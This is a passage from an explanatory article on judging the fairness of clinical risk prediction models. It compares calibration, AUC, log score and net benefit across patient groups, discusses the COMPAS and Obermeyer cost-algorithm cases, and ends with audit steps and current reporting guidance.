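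The results for the fitted models largely matched the theory. Controlling for the features removed the gap in log score only under covariate shift, or when the features predicted a person's group almost perfectly. Controlling for the outcome removed the gap only under label shift, and only if the model did not use group membership. The same pattern held for AUC, the true-positive and true-negative rates and several other metrics.

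Adding each person's group as an input improved the log score in every setting except covariate shift and the one where the group could already be inferred from the other features. It also calibrated the scores within each group. But the true-positive and true-negative rates often moved in opposite directions, so an auditor who checked only one of them could have chosen the worse model.

The real data came from the US Census Bureau's survey of California for 2013–2018. One task was to predict whether a working adult earned more than $50,000, and the other was to predict whether someone on a low income had public health insurance. Base rates varied widely by race and ethnicity. For example, about 50% of White people earned more than $50,000, compared with about 20% of Hispanic people. A rule that always guessed "no" on the income task would therefore be right for about 80% of Hispanic people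 and 50% of White people.

For income, the features accounted for much of the gap between groups, and adding race and ethnicity to the model helped only slightly. For insurance, the features generally did not account for the gaps, and adding race and ethnicity improved predictions for nearly every group. Nobody knows the true causal structure behind these data, so the results can't confirm the theory the way the simulations do. But they do show that the method can reveal a difference between two tasks that an ordinary comparison of metrics would not show.

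### How controlling for a variable can excuse a bad model

Pfohl and colleagues warn that a controlled evaluation can mislead when the model fits the data poorly. Suppose the model fails to identify high-risk patients in Groups A and E and gives everyone a score of 10%.

| | Group A | Group E | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log score with correct risks | 0.395 | 0.346 | 0.049 |
| Log score if everyone scores 10% | 0.545 | 0.391 | 0.154 |
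| Difference after controlling for features | 0 | 0 | |

The bad model triples the gap because Group A has more of the patients it gets wrong. The controlled evaluation still gives zero for both models, since patients with the same features get the same treatment in both groups. An auditor could report that the patients' features "explain" the disparity, even though a better model would remove two thirds of it.

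Controlling for the scores has a similar weakness. Groups A and B are an extreme case because they have no scores in common, so reweighting the pool to match Group B's scores gives us Group B back. The difference is zero even though the model predicts 475 deaths in Group B instead of 130. The same thing happens when we control for features that reveal a patient's group. This may be a practical problem for medical images, because models can recognise a patient's recorded race from them.

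A result of zero after controlling therefore counts in a model's favour only if there is separate evidence that its scores are right. We have that evidence for Group A, so its lower accuracy and AUC are not signs of unfair treatment. The same reasoning does not apply to Group B's worse log score, which comes entirely from miscalibration.

### Why some fairness criteria conflict

If a model can be fair despite a gap in these metrics, perhaps it should equalise something else. The best-known dispute over what to equalise concerns COMPAS, a score that US courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In 2016, journalists at ProPublica reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as White ones to have been labelled high-risk. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, replied that among defendants labelled high-risk, similar shares of both races reoffended.

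Both claims were true, and Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, shows why. Let the positive predictive value (PPV) be the share of flagged people who have the outcome, and the miss rate be one minus the true-positive rate. Then

false-positive rate = base rate / (1 − base rate) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − miss rate)

When base rates differ, no model that flags anyone correctly and raises any false alarms can have the same PPV, miss rate and false-positive rate in both groups. In Group A, 200 of 1,000 patients die. With a miss rate of 0.4, the model flags 120 of them, and with a PPV of 0.6, it also raises 80 false alarms. The false-positive rate is therefore 10% of the 800 survivors. In a group where 130 of 1,000 patients die, the same miss rate and PPV give 78 flagged deaths and 52 false alarms, so the false-positive rate is 6% of the 870 survivors.

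A hospital that wanted a 6% false-positive rate in both groups would have to let another metric differ. If it kept the PPV at 60%, the miss rate in Group A would rise from 40% to 64%. If it instead accepted a 10% false-positive rate and a 40% miss rate in both groups, the PPV in the group with fewer deaths would fall to 47%. Chouldechova thinks letting the PPV differ may be the better choice in some cases, since the alternatives help people who have the outcome at the expense of those who don't, or the reverse.

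In the COMPAS data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of White defendants reoffended, so equal PPVs made unequal error rates unavoidable.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a related result that needs no threshold. They consider three conditions:

- The scores are calibrated within each group.
- People with the outcome have the same average score in each group.
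- People without the outcome have the same average score in each group.

All three can hold together only if the groups have equal base rates or the model predicts every outcome with certainty. To see why, let x be the average score of patients who die and y the average score of those who survive, in both groups. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate π, so

πx + (1 − π)y = π, or y = π(1 − x + y)

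For given x and y, only one base rate can satisfy this equation, unless y is 0 and x is 1. In that case every patient who dies has a score of 100% and every survivor has a score of 0%.

For example, Groups A and C both have correct scores from the same test, but patients who died had an average score of 40% in Group A and 15% in Group C. Someone who judged the model by the second condition would say that it underrates the danger to dying patients in Group C. Their scores are lower only because deaths are rarer in that group and the test is imperfect.

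Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that if a model comes close to meeting all three conditions, the groups must have nearly equal base rates or the predictions must be nearly perfect. The result applies to human judges as well as algorithms.

The conflict between Groups A and B disappears when the hospital recalibrates Group B, so these theorems do not explain it. The hospital would be wrong to excuse it as an unavoidable trade-off.

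### What a fair model owes each group

People have defended at least four versions of the premise that a fair model serves every group equally well.

ProPublica's criticism of COMPAS assumed that error rates should be equal. The computer scientist Moritz Hardt and colleagues formalised this view in 2016 as equalised odds. On this view, people with the same outcome should have had the same chance of being misclassified. As Kleinberg and colleagues put it, survivors in a group with higher scores "have done nothing to warrant these higher scores". Chouldechova adds that if a high-risk label brings a fixed extra penalty, the average extra penalty for people who don't reoffend is proportional to their group's false-positive rate. In hospitals a flag more often brings help, so the miss rate is more worrying than the false-positive rate.

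The main objection to treating unequal error rates as evidence of unfairness is that these rates depend on how many patients have risks close to the threshold. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, call this the problem of infra-marginality. Suppose a hospital flags every patient with a risk of at least 20%. In Group A it flags the 200 patients at 60% risk, and the false-positive rate is 10%. In Group D it flags the 500 patients at 25% risk, and the false-positive rate is 47%, although the scores are correct and the threshold is the same in both groups.

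To bring Group D's rate down to 10%, the hospital could flag only 107 of those 500 patients. It would then identify 27 of the 200 patients who die, instead of 125. Equalising the error rates would therefore harm Group D, the group that seemed to be at a disadvantage.

Other defenders of COMPAS used calibration within groups as their standard, which Chouldechova notes is also widely accepted in educational testing. It is appealing because a score then means the same thing in each group, so a doctor has no reason to read a 30% risk differently depending on the patient's race. Whether a model is calibrated can still depend on which groups we compare. COMPAS was roughly calibrated by race, but Corbett-Davies and Goel show that women with a score of 7 reoffended about as often as men with a score of 5.

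More basically, a model can be calibrated while ignoring useful information. Corbett-Davies and Goel compare this to redlining, in which a bank refuses loans to people in certain neighbourhoods. A bank could score applicants only by neighbourhood and ignore their income and credit history. The scores might match the default rates of both majority and minority applicants, but creditworthy people in poor areas would still be denied loans. Similarly, a hospital could give everyone in Group A a score of 20%. The scores would be perfectly calibrated but would fail to identify the 200 patients whose risk is 60%. A developer can do this accidentally by leaving out a predictor that matters for one group.

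Requiring equal AUCs would rule out that abuse, because the abuse would lower Group A's AUC to 0.5. Criminologists have used this standard to compare racial groups, and Kallus and Zhou's cross-group AUC extends it to shared lists. In *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models*, Matos, Van Calster and colleagues (2026) reviewed 63 fairness metrics. They recommend comparing AUCs alongside a measure of calibration, but advise against comparing accuracy, and against using cross-group AUCs until there is more evidence on how they behave. They also advise caution in using gaps in log score, because the score reflects both ranking and calibration.

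Comparing AUCs helps describe a model, but requiring them to be equal makes little sense when the groups differ in case mix. Group D's AUC of 0.578 is the highest achievable with its records, so the only way to equalise the two groups is to lower Group A's AUC from 0.750 by making its predictions worse. The hospital would have to replace about 69% of Group A's scores with random ones without helping anyone in Group D, which philosophers call levelling down.

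Matos and colleagues suggest aiming for a minimum acceptable performance in every group instead of equal performance. This avoids levelling down, but the minimum still has to suit the metric. If the minimum were an AUC of 0.7, Group D could not meet it, while Group B would meet it easily even though its scores are wrong.

Corbett-Davies and Goel would drop equality between groups as a goal and give each group the most benefit that the available information allows, even if the metrics then differ. In their view, a hospital should estimate each patient's risk as well as it can, using group membership if that helps, and then apply one threshold to everyone. If treatment has the same benefits and harms in both groups, this makes the best decision for each patient, and therefore for each group. Pfohl and colleagues start from a similar assumption, though they stress that it needs justifying in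 each case.

This seems the best of the four views for most clinical models, because it is based on what happens to patients. But Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that a single threshold may be wrong if errors do more harm in one group than another, if there are too few beds for everyone above the threshold, or if treating one person affects others.

Whether a model makes the best use of the available information for each group is harder to check than whether its metrics are equal. An auditor can see that two AUCs differ, but usually can't see how high each could have been. A model can also pass this check when the data reflects an injustice, such as a hospital running fewer tests on one group. A large gap between groups is therefore a good reason to ask what other data the hospital could collect, even when the model makes the best use of the data it has.

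### When the recorded outcome is itself biased

So far we have assumed that the records correctly show who had the outcome. If they don't, accuracy, AUC and the log score can all be wrong at once, because each compares the model's predictions with the same faulty records.

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), studied a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The algorithm was meant to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but it predicted patients' future costs. The health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, partly because Black patients had worse access to care. Their lower predicted costs made them look healthier than they were.

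The study compared 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one academic hospital. Obermeyer and colleagues found that, at the score that automatically qualified a patient for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Removing the disparity would have raised the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

An audit of the predictions would probably have missed this, because the scores predicted costs well and the mistake was choosing to predict costs. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* notes that costs were equally predictable for Black and White patients.

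Each metric can be misleading. Suppose Group F has the same pattern of risk as Group A, but the outcome is depression, and doctors record only half of the cases. A model fitted to the group's records learns risks of 5% and 30% instead of the true 10% and 60%.

| | Group A | Group F, judged by the records | Group F, judged by actual illness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 20% | 10% | 20% |
| Accuracy at 0.5 | 84.0% | 90.0% | 80.0% |
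| AUC | 0.750 | 0.722 | 0.750 |
| Log score | 0.395 | 0.281 | 0.450 |
| Predicted cases / actual cases | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

According to the records, the model has better accuracy and a better log score in Group F than in Group A, and it is perfectly calibrated in Group F. But it predicts only half of the illness that Group F actually has, and it flags nobody in that group at a threshold of 0.5. Group F's slightly lower AUC is also misleading, because the model ranks patients equally well in both groups.

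Data that leave out some patients can have the same effect. In one simulation by Pfohl and colleagues, the data included half of the people with the outcome in one group and a quarter in the other, but 80% of the people without it in both groups. A model that fits these data perfectly would predict a risk of 38% in the first group and 24% in the second for people whose real risk is 50%. It would still appear perfectly calibrated on any test set sampled in the same way.

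Death is harder to overlook than depression, so the intensive-care studies are less exposed to this problem, though deaths in hospital also depend on which patients go home or to a hospice to die. The COMPAS debate is more exposed because, as Chouldechova points out, the data show only who was caught reoffending. In the statistics she cites, US police forces cleared only 46% of violent crimes and 19% of property crimes.

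Matos and colleagues suggest that auditors who distrust the outcome should compare groups without using it, for example by checking whether the model flags similar shares of each. They think this might have exposed the cost algorithm earlier, but the published figures make that doubtful. Black patients had a slightly higher average score than White patients (the 52nd percentile against the 50th), and they made up 18% of the programme but 12% of the sample. A check for equal shares would have suggested that the algorithm favoured them.

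Obermeyer and colleagues found the bias by comparing the algorithm's scores with a second measure of health, the number of chronic conditions. According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, the manufacturer confirmed the bias in data on more than 3.5 million patients. It then worked with the researchers on a version that instead predicted a combination of cost and health, which reduced the bias by 86% on one measure.

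## How to read metrics that conflict

When metrics rank two groups differently, which metric matters most depends on how the hospital uses the risk scores. It might tell patients their risk, fill a limited number of places in order of risk, or treat everyone above a threshold. An error in the scores can be serious in one use and harmless in another.

If doctors quote the scores to patients, the probabilities have to be right in each group, and the calibration curve is the best evidence of whether they are. In Group B, doctors would tell 850 patients that they had a 40% chance of dying in hospital, although only 4% of them die. The AUC doesn't reflect this error, and the log score suggests a problem but doesn't identify it.

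When places are scarce, patients' positions on the shared list determine who gets one. Suppose Groups A and B compete for 600 closely monitored beds. The first 350 go to the patients who score 0.9 and 0.6. With the original scores, the other 250 go to Group B patients who score 0.4, of whom about 10 die. After recalibration, they go to Group A patients with a 10% risk, of whom about 25 die. Of the 330 patients who die, 241 then get a bed instead of 226, and Group A gets 450 beds instead of 200.

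With 350 beds or fewer, the same patients would get beds with or without recalibration. AUC averages over the whole list, so a hospital that knows its capacity should also count how many of the patients who die in each group would have had a bed.

If the hospital treats everyone above a threshold, the most relevant measure is net benefit at that threshold.

### Net benefit

Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin proposed net benefit in 2006. For a threshold t,

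net benefit = true positives / N − (false positives / N) × t / (1 − t)

where N is the number of patients. The last factor is the odds of the threshold, which says how bad a false alarm is compared with missing a patient who needs treatment. A hospital that treats at a 20% risk accepts four unnecessary treatments for each necessary one, so each false positive counts as a quarter of a true positive. Flagging nobody has a net benefit of zero.

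| Threshold 0.2 | Flagged | True positives | False positives | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 200 | 120 | 80 | 0.120 − 0.25 × 0.080 = 0.1000 |
| Group B | 1,000 | 130 | 870 | 0.130 − 0.25 × 0.870 = −0.0875 |
| Group B, recalibrated | 150 | 96 | 54 | 0.096 − 0.25 × 0.054 = 0.0825 |

Every patient in Group B scores above 0.2, so the hospital treats them all, and these patients would be better off without the model. Part of the mistake was to measure accuracy at 0.5, a threshold that nobody uses. Accuracy at 0.5 is 91.2% both before and after recalibration, so it doesn't reveal the problem. Accuracy at 0.2 would have revealed it, since it is only 13.0% before recalibration.

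Accuracy can still mislead at the right threshold. Recalibrating the ovarian tumour model ADNEX lowered its accuracy at the 10% threshold, as described earlier, but Van Calster and colleagues found that its net benefit rose slightly, from 0.443 to 0.444.

Net benefit is easier to interpret when compared with that of the alternatives. Giving all 894 women in that study advanced surgery would have had a net benefit of 0.428, so the original model's advantage was about 0.014. Dividing this by the odds at the threshold (1/9) gives 0.13, which is equivalent to sparing 13 in every 100 women an unnecessary advanced operation without missing any more cancers.

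A decision curve plots net benefit over a range of thresholds, which helps when doctors disagree about the right one. Four points on the curves for our groups are:

| Threshold | Group A | Group B | Group B, recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1111 | 0.0333 | 0.0900 |
| 0.2 | 0.1000 | −0.0875 | 0.0825 |
| 0.3 | 0.0857 | −0.2429 | 0.0729 |
| 0.5 | 0.0400 | 0.0420 | 0.0420 |

In Group B, using the original scores does more harm than good at any threshold between 13% and 40%, but no harm at 50%. Group A's scores are perfectly calibrated, but at thresholds of 10% or less, using them is no better than treating everyone in the group.

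### How much of the loss comes from miscalibration

The last two columns of the table differ only because of miscalibration. *Net benefit, calibration, threshold selection, and training objectives for algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Xu and colleagues, 2022) calls the higher figure the calibrated net benefit. This is the net benefit after the hospital moves the score threshold to the point where the observed risk equals the intended threshold. For Group B, an intended threshold of 20% corresponds to a score of about 0.70. At this intended threshold, miscalibration lowers net benefit by 0.170 per patient in Group B and does not change it in Group A.

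They used this measure to test whether training a model to be "fair" helps patients. Their models predicted ten-year risk of heart attack and stroke from US insurance claims, to guide whether to start a statin at risk thresholds of 7.5% and 20%. They compared one ordinary model for everyone with separate models for each group, models penalised for unequal AUCs or log scores, and models trained to do as well as possible in the worst-off group. Some alternatives had a slightly higher net benefit than the ordinary model in some groups, but none had a higher calibrated net benefit in any group. The gains came from better calibration, and a hospital could get them more simply by recalibrating the ordinary model or moving the threshold.

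Heavily penalising unequal error rates lowered net benefit in every racial and ethnic group, mostly because the scores became miscalibrated. Moving the thresholds recovered most of the loss but made the error rates unequal again.

These results assume that the outcome is recorded equally well in every group and that the hospital can treat everyone above the threshold.

### Why net benefit also needs care across groups

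Net benefit can't exceed the base rate, because even a perfect model can find only the patients who have the outcome. The maximum is therefore 0.20 in Group A and 0.13 in Group B. After recalibration, Group B still has a lower net benefit than Group A at a threshold of 0.2 (0.0825 vs. 0.1000), but it reaches a larger share of its maximum (63% vs. 50%).

The effect is larger in Group C. The same test as in Group A gives correct scores there, but only 5% of patients die. The model flags 125 patients, 30 of whom die, for a net benefit of 0.006. This is low because most patients in Group C were never going to die, so a model can do less for them, not because anyone treated the group badly.

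It is therefore safer to make the main comparison within each group, checking whether the model is better than treating everyone, better than treating nobody, and as good as its own recalibrated version. At a threshold of 0.2, Group B's original scores only match treating everyone, are no better than treating nobody, and are worse than the recalibrated scores.

Benitez-Aurioles, Joules and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit*, adapt the measure for comparisons between groups. They point out that treating nobody has a net benefit of zero in every group, even though it leaves more people with untreated disease where the disease is common. The usual formula drops a term that is the same for every model but differs between groups. They put it back:

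subgroup net benefit = 1 − base rate + λ × net benefit

λ is the share of harm that treatment prevents in a patient who would otherwise have the outcome. A value of 1 means nobody in the group suffers from the outcome, and 0 means everyone has it and nobody is treated.

One of their examples used data on 477,558 people in UK Biobank, a large health study. The model predicted who would develop type 2 diabetes within five years, so that doctors could refer people above a 15% risk to a lifestyle programme. They set λ at 0.58, based on a trial of such a programme. The figures are per 10,000 people:

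| Ethnic group | Nobody referred | Referred by a model that uses ethnicity | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 9,801 | 9,808 | 7 |
| Other | 9,679 | 9,690 | 11 |
| Black | 9,572 | 9,597 | 25 |
| Asian | 9,380 | 9,435 | 55 |

The gap between White and Asian people narrowed from 421 to 373. A model without ethnicity underestimated Asian people's risk, and its subgroup net benefit for them was 32 lower (95% confidence interval 16 to 49).

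A narrower gap is not always good news. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues also tried referring a random 5% of people, which narrowed the gap by 25 but harmed both groups. The same thing can happen in our example. Suppose treatment prevents half of the deaths it could prevent, so λ is 0.5:

| Threshold 0.2 | Nobody treated | Original scores | Group B recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.800 | 0.850 | 0.850 |
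| Group B | 0.870 | 0.826 | 0.911 |
| Size of the gap | 0.070 | 0.024 | 0.061 |

The original scores look fairest if the gap between groups is the only measure, but only because they harm the group that was better off. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues prefer to raise the value in the worst-off group, which makes the recalibrated scores best (0.850). Despite that harm, the original scores would still rank above no model at all under this rule (0.826 against 0.800). An auditor should therefore look at each group's gain or loss before comparing the groups.

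When there is no limit on treatment, choosing the best model and threshold for each group is also best for the population as a whole. Limited capacity can force a choice between benefit to one group and benefit overall. In a second example, on lung cancer screening, Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues allowed scans for only 3% of people and tried different thresholds for the most deprived fifth of the population and for everyone else. Among the efficient choices, moving from one extreme to the other changed the overall result by only 0.8 per 10,000 but changed the result for the most deprived fifth by 4.2. A small overall loss could therefore bring a larger gain for the people with the most lung cancer, but someone still has to decide whether to accept that trade-off once it has been measured.

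### Common conflicts and what to do about them

| Pattern in one group compared with another | Likely cause | Check | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher accuracy, equal AUC | A different base rate, or scores that are too high or low near the threshold | Reweight to a common base rate; compare calibration near the threshold | Recalibrate if the scores are wrong; otherwise leave the model alone |
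| Higher AUC, worse log score | Miscalibration in this group | Calibration curve and miscalibration term | Recalibrate this group |
| Lower AUC, good calibration | Risks that are close together, or missing information | Which tests or records this group lacks | Collect better predictors; don't worsen the other group's predictions |
| Better log score, lower AUC | A rarer outcome in this group, or miscalibration in the other | Entropy of each base rate; miscalibration term in both groups | Don't read the log score as better service; recalibrate the other group if needed |
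| Equal AUCs within groups, unequal ranking across groups | Scores that are wrong in one group, or different base rates | Calibration in each group; who would get the places | Recalibrate if the scores are wrong; otherwise decide who should have priority |

The table lists likely causes, not proofs, and one pattern can have several causes at once.

Two rows of the table can describe the same comparison, because if one group has a higher AUC and a worse log score, the other has a lower AUC and a better log score. Groups A and B fit this pattern because Group B's scores are miscalibrated, but the pattern can also appear when both groups' scores are well calibrated. After recalibration, Group B has a higher AUC than Group C (0.838 against 0.750) but a worse log score (0.241 against 0.164), because deaths are rarer in Group C. Recalibrating either group again would not help.

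Ranking across groups can also be unequal when the scores are correct. Groups A and C both have correct scores and an AUC of 0.750. Counting ties as half, a patient from Group A who dies scores higher than a survivor from Group C 96% of the time, while a patient from Group C who dies scores higher than a survivor from Group A 54% of the time. The rates differ because a positive test means a 60% risk in Group A and a 24% risk in Group C. Raising Group C's scores to close the gap would move beds from patients at higher risk to patients at lower risk.

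### One audit from start to finish

Suppose the hospital with Groups A and B wants to audit its mortality model, which it uses to start treatment at a 20% risk.

The audit should begin by counting deaths, because their number limits what it can detect. Group A has 200 deaths and Group B has 130. Van Calster and colleagues cite early advice to have at least 100 to 200 patients in the smaller outcome category, and note that newer methods calculate the number needed for a particular study. The 95% confidence interval for the standardised mortality ratio is about 0.88 to 1.13 in Group A and 0.23 to 0.32 in Group B. Group B's interval is so far below 1 that chance is very unlikely to explain its low ratio.

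*Considerations in the reliability and fairness audits of predictive models* (Lu, Sattler and colleagues, 2022) reports an audit of two models at Stanford that predict death within about a year. Doctors would use them to choose patients for conversations about their wishes for future care. For primary care, with an expected base rate of 20%, the researchers calculated that they needed 176 patients. With that sample size, the ratio of observed to predicted events would have a 95% interval of 0.74 to 1.34 if the model predicted the right total.

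That means only about 35 events, enough to detect an error like Group B's but not an overprediction of 10% or 20%. Narrowing the interval to between 0.90 and 1.11 would take about 280 events in each group.

The next things to check are the base rates, 20% and 13%, and whether the outcome means the same thing in both groups. Death in hospital is a fairly reliable outcome, but Lu and colleagues did not want to wait years for deaths. They asked doctors whether they would be surprised if a patient died within one or two years, and counted "no" as the outcome. In Hospital Medicine, the ratio of observed to predicted events was 2.5 for one model and 1.5 for the other.

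These figures are hard to read as proof of underprediction, because a doctor may reasonably expect a patient to survive and still not be surprised if the patient dies. The figures could also hide bias if doctors judge some groups' chances of survival less accurately than others'.

The hospital should then draw a calibration curve for each group. Group A's points lie on the diagonal, where predicted and observed risks are equal, while Group B's lie far below it. With real data, the curve needs a confidence band and a plot of how many patients have each score, because a large error where there are few patients may matter little.

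The decomposition then shows that Group B's log score is worse than Group A's only because of miscalibration, so the hospital has no reason to look for new predictors before it recalibrates the probabilities.

The audit shouldn't stop there even if the miscalibration term is small. In the earlier example, a group with an 8% death rate gets scores from a model fitted to patients with a 12% death rate. The wrong base rate worsens the log score by only 0.007. But at a treatment threshold of 5%, the model flags everyone instead of only those with a positive test, and net benefit falls by about a quarter, from 0.043 to 0.032.

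For our two groups, net benefit at the real threshold of 0.2 resolves the conflict between the metrics by showing that the model helps Group A and harms Group B. The hospital should stop using that threshold in Group B at once. Raising it to about 0.70 would restore the right treatment decisions, but doctors would still see the wrong probabilities, so recalibration is the better fix. The hospital should also look for the cause, because a problem such as a laboratory measurement that means something different in Group B could affect other models too.

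Finally, the hospital should repeat the whole audit on patients whose data it did not use for recalibration. It should check whether Group B's log score and net benefit improve, because the correction does not change the AUC or the accuracy at the 0.5 threshold.

The check also needs repeating over time. Matos and colleagues describe a study of surgical patients at US veterans' hospitals in which a pneumonia model's accuracy fell more for Black patients than for White patients over ten years. This effect is called fairness drift.

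The Stanford audit took 115 person-hours over eight to ten months, and the obstacles clinicians named most often were poor demographic data and lack of access to data. But all ten clinicians surveyed said subgroup results would affect their decision to use a model, and nine said the same about subgroup calibration.

### What current guidance recommends

The most detailed guidance on metrics is Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models*, the published version of the paper that used ADNEX as its example. It judges 32 measures by whether correct probabilities give the best expected result, and by whether the measure keeps statistical performance separate from the value of decisions or else weighs the harms of errors properly. Seventeen measures pass both tests. The paper recommends reporting four things:

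- AUC
- a calibration plot
- a measure of clinical usefulness, such as net benefit with a decision curve
- a plot of the risk scores of patients with and without the outcome

The log score passes both tests but is not on the recommended list. In the preprint, Van Calster and colleagues explain that the log score is convenient for comparing models on the same patients, but that separate measures of ranking and calibration are often more informative. This seems right for a routine audit. Applied to each group, the recommended measures would show Group B's problem in the calibration plot and the decision curve. The log score is still useful for weighing ranking and calibration against each other.

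Most fairness research has not measured calibration or clinical usefulness. *Towards Clinical AI Fairness* (2024), a review of about 270 studies, found that 184 compared groups by performance measures such as accuracy or error rates, but only nine took calibration into account. Matos and colleagues reviewed 42 papers, almost half of them from AI research rather than medicine or ethics, and found 63 fairness metrics. Of these, 19 were designed for health care, and only one, subgroup net benefit, measured clinical usefulness. They recommend this metric where there is a clear clinical rationale, but say it needs more testing on real data.

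In the version of their paper published in *Epidemiology* in December 2025, its developers, Benitez-Aurioles, Joules and colleagues, recommend reporting it routinely for new models, according to a summary from THIS Institute, a health-care research centre in Cambridge. Routine reporting may be premature, because the result depends on an assumed treatment effect, and the diabetes example used the same effect for every ethnic group. Ordinary net benefit in each group, alongside the base rates, needs fewer assumptions and already shows whether the model does harm.

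Researchers also disagree about confidence intervals. Van Calster and colleagues recommend them for most measures, but in the preprint they make an exception for clinical usefulness and describe the issue as a recent debate. The argument against using intervals there is that a hospital that must choose now should take the option with the highest expected benefit, even if the difference is not statistically significant. Matos and colleagues want fairness metrics to be reported with estimates of uncertainty.

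These positions are compatible if they address different questions. A hospital need not rely on an interval to decide whether to switch off a model that appears to harm Group B, but an interval does help it judge whether a difference between groups is real and whether to collect more data.

For people publishing a study, the main reporting guideline is TRIPOD+AI. Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024), in *TRIPOD+AI statement*, set out 27 main items, several of which concern subgroups. They ask researchers to:

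- describe known health inequalities between groups
- say whether they prepared the data and assessed the outcome in the same way across groups
- report differences between key demographic groups
- give performance estimates with confidence intervals, including for key subgroups
- describe any recalibration for particular groups, and the results
- explain any steps they took to make the model fair

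The guideline doesn't specify which metrics to use. A study could follow it by reporting only AUC for each group, with intervals, and still miss an error like Group B's.

US regulators are still working on their approach to AI. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper asking for views on how to assess and monitor medical devices that use generative AI. The paper sets no requirements and doesn't focus on risk models like the ones discussed here. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that the agency has made AI guidance a priority for the 2027 fiscal year.
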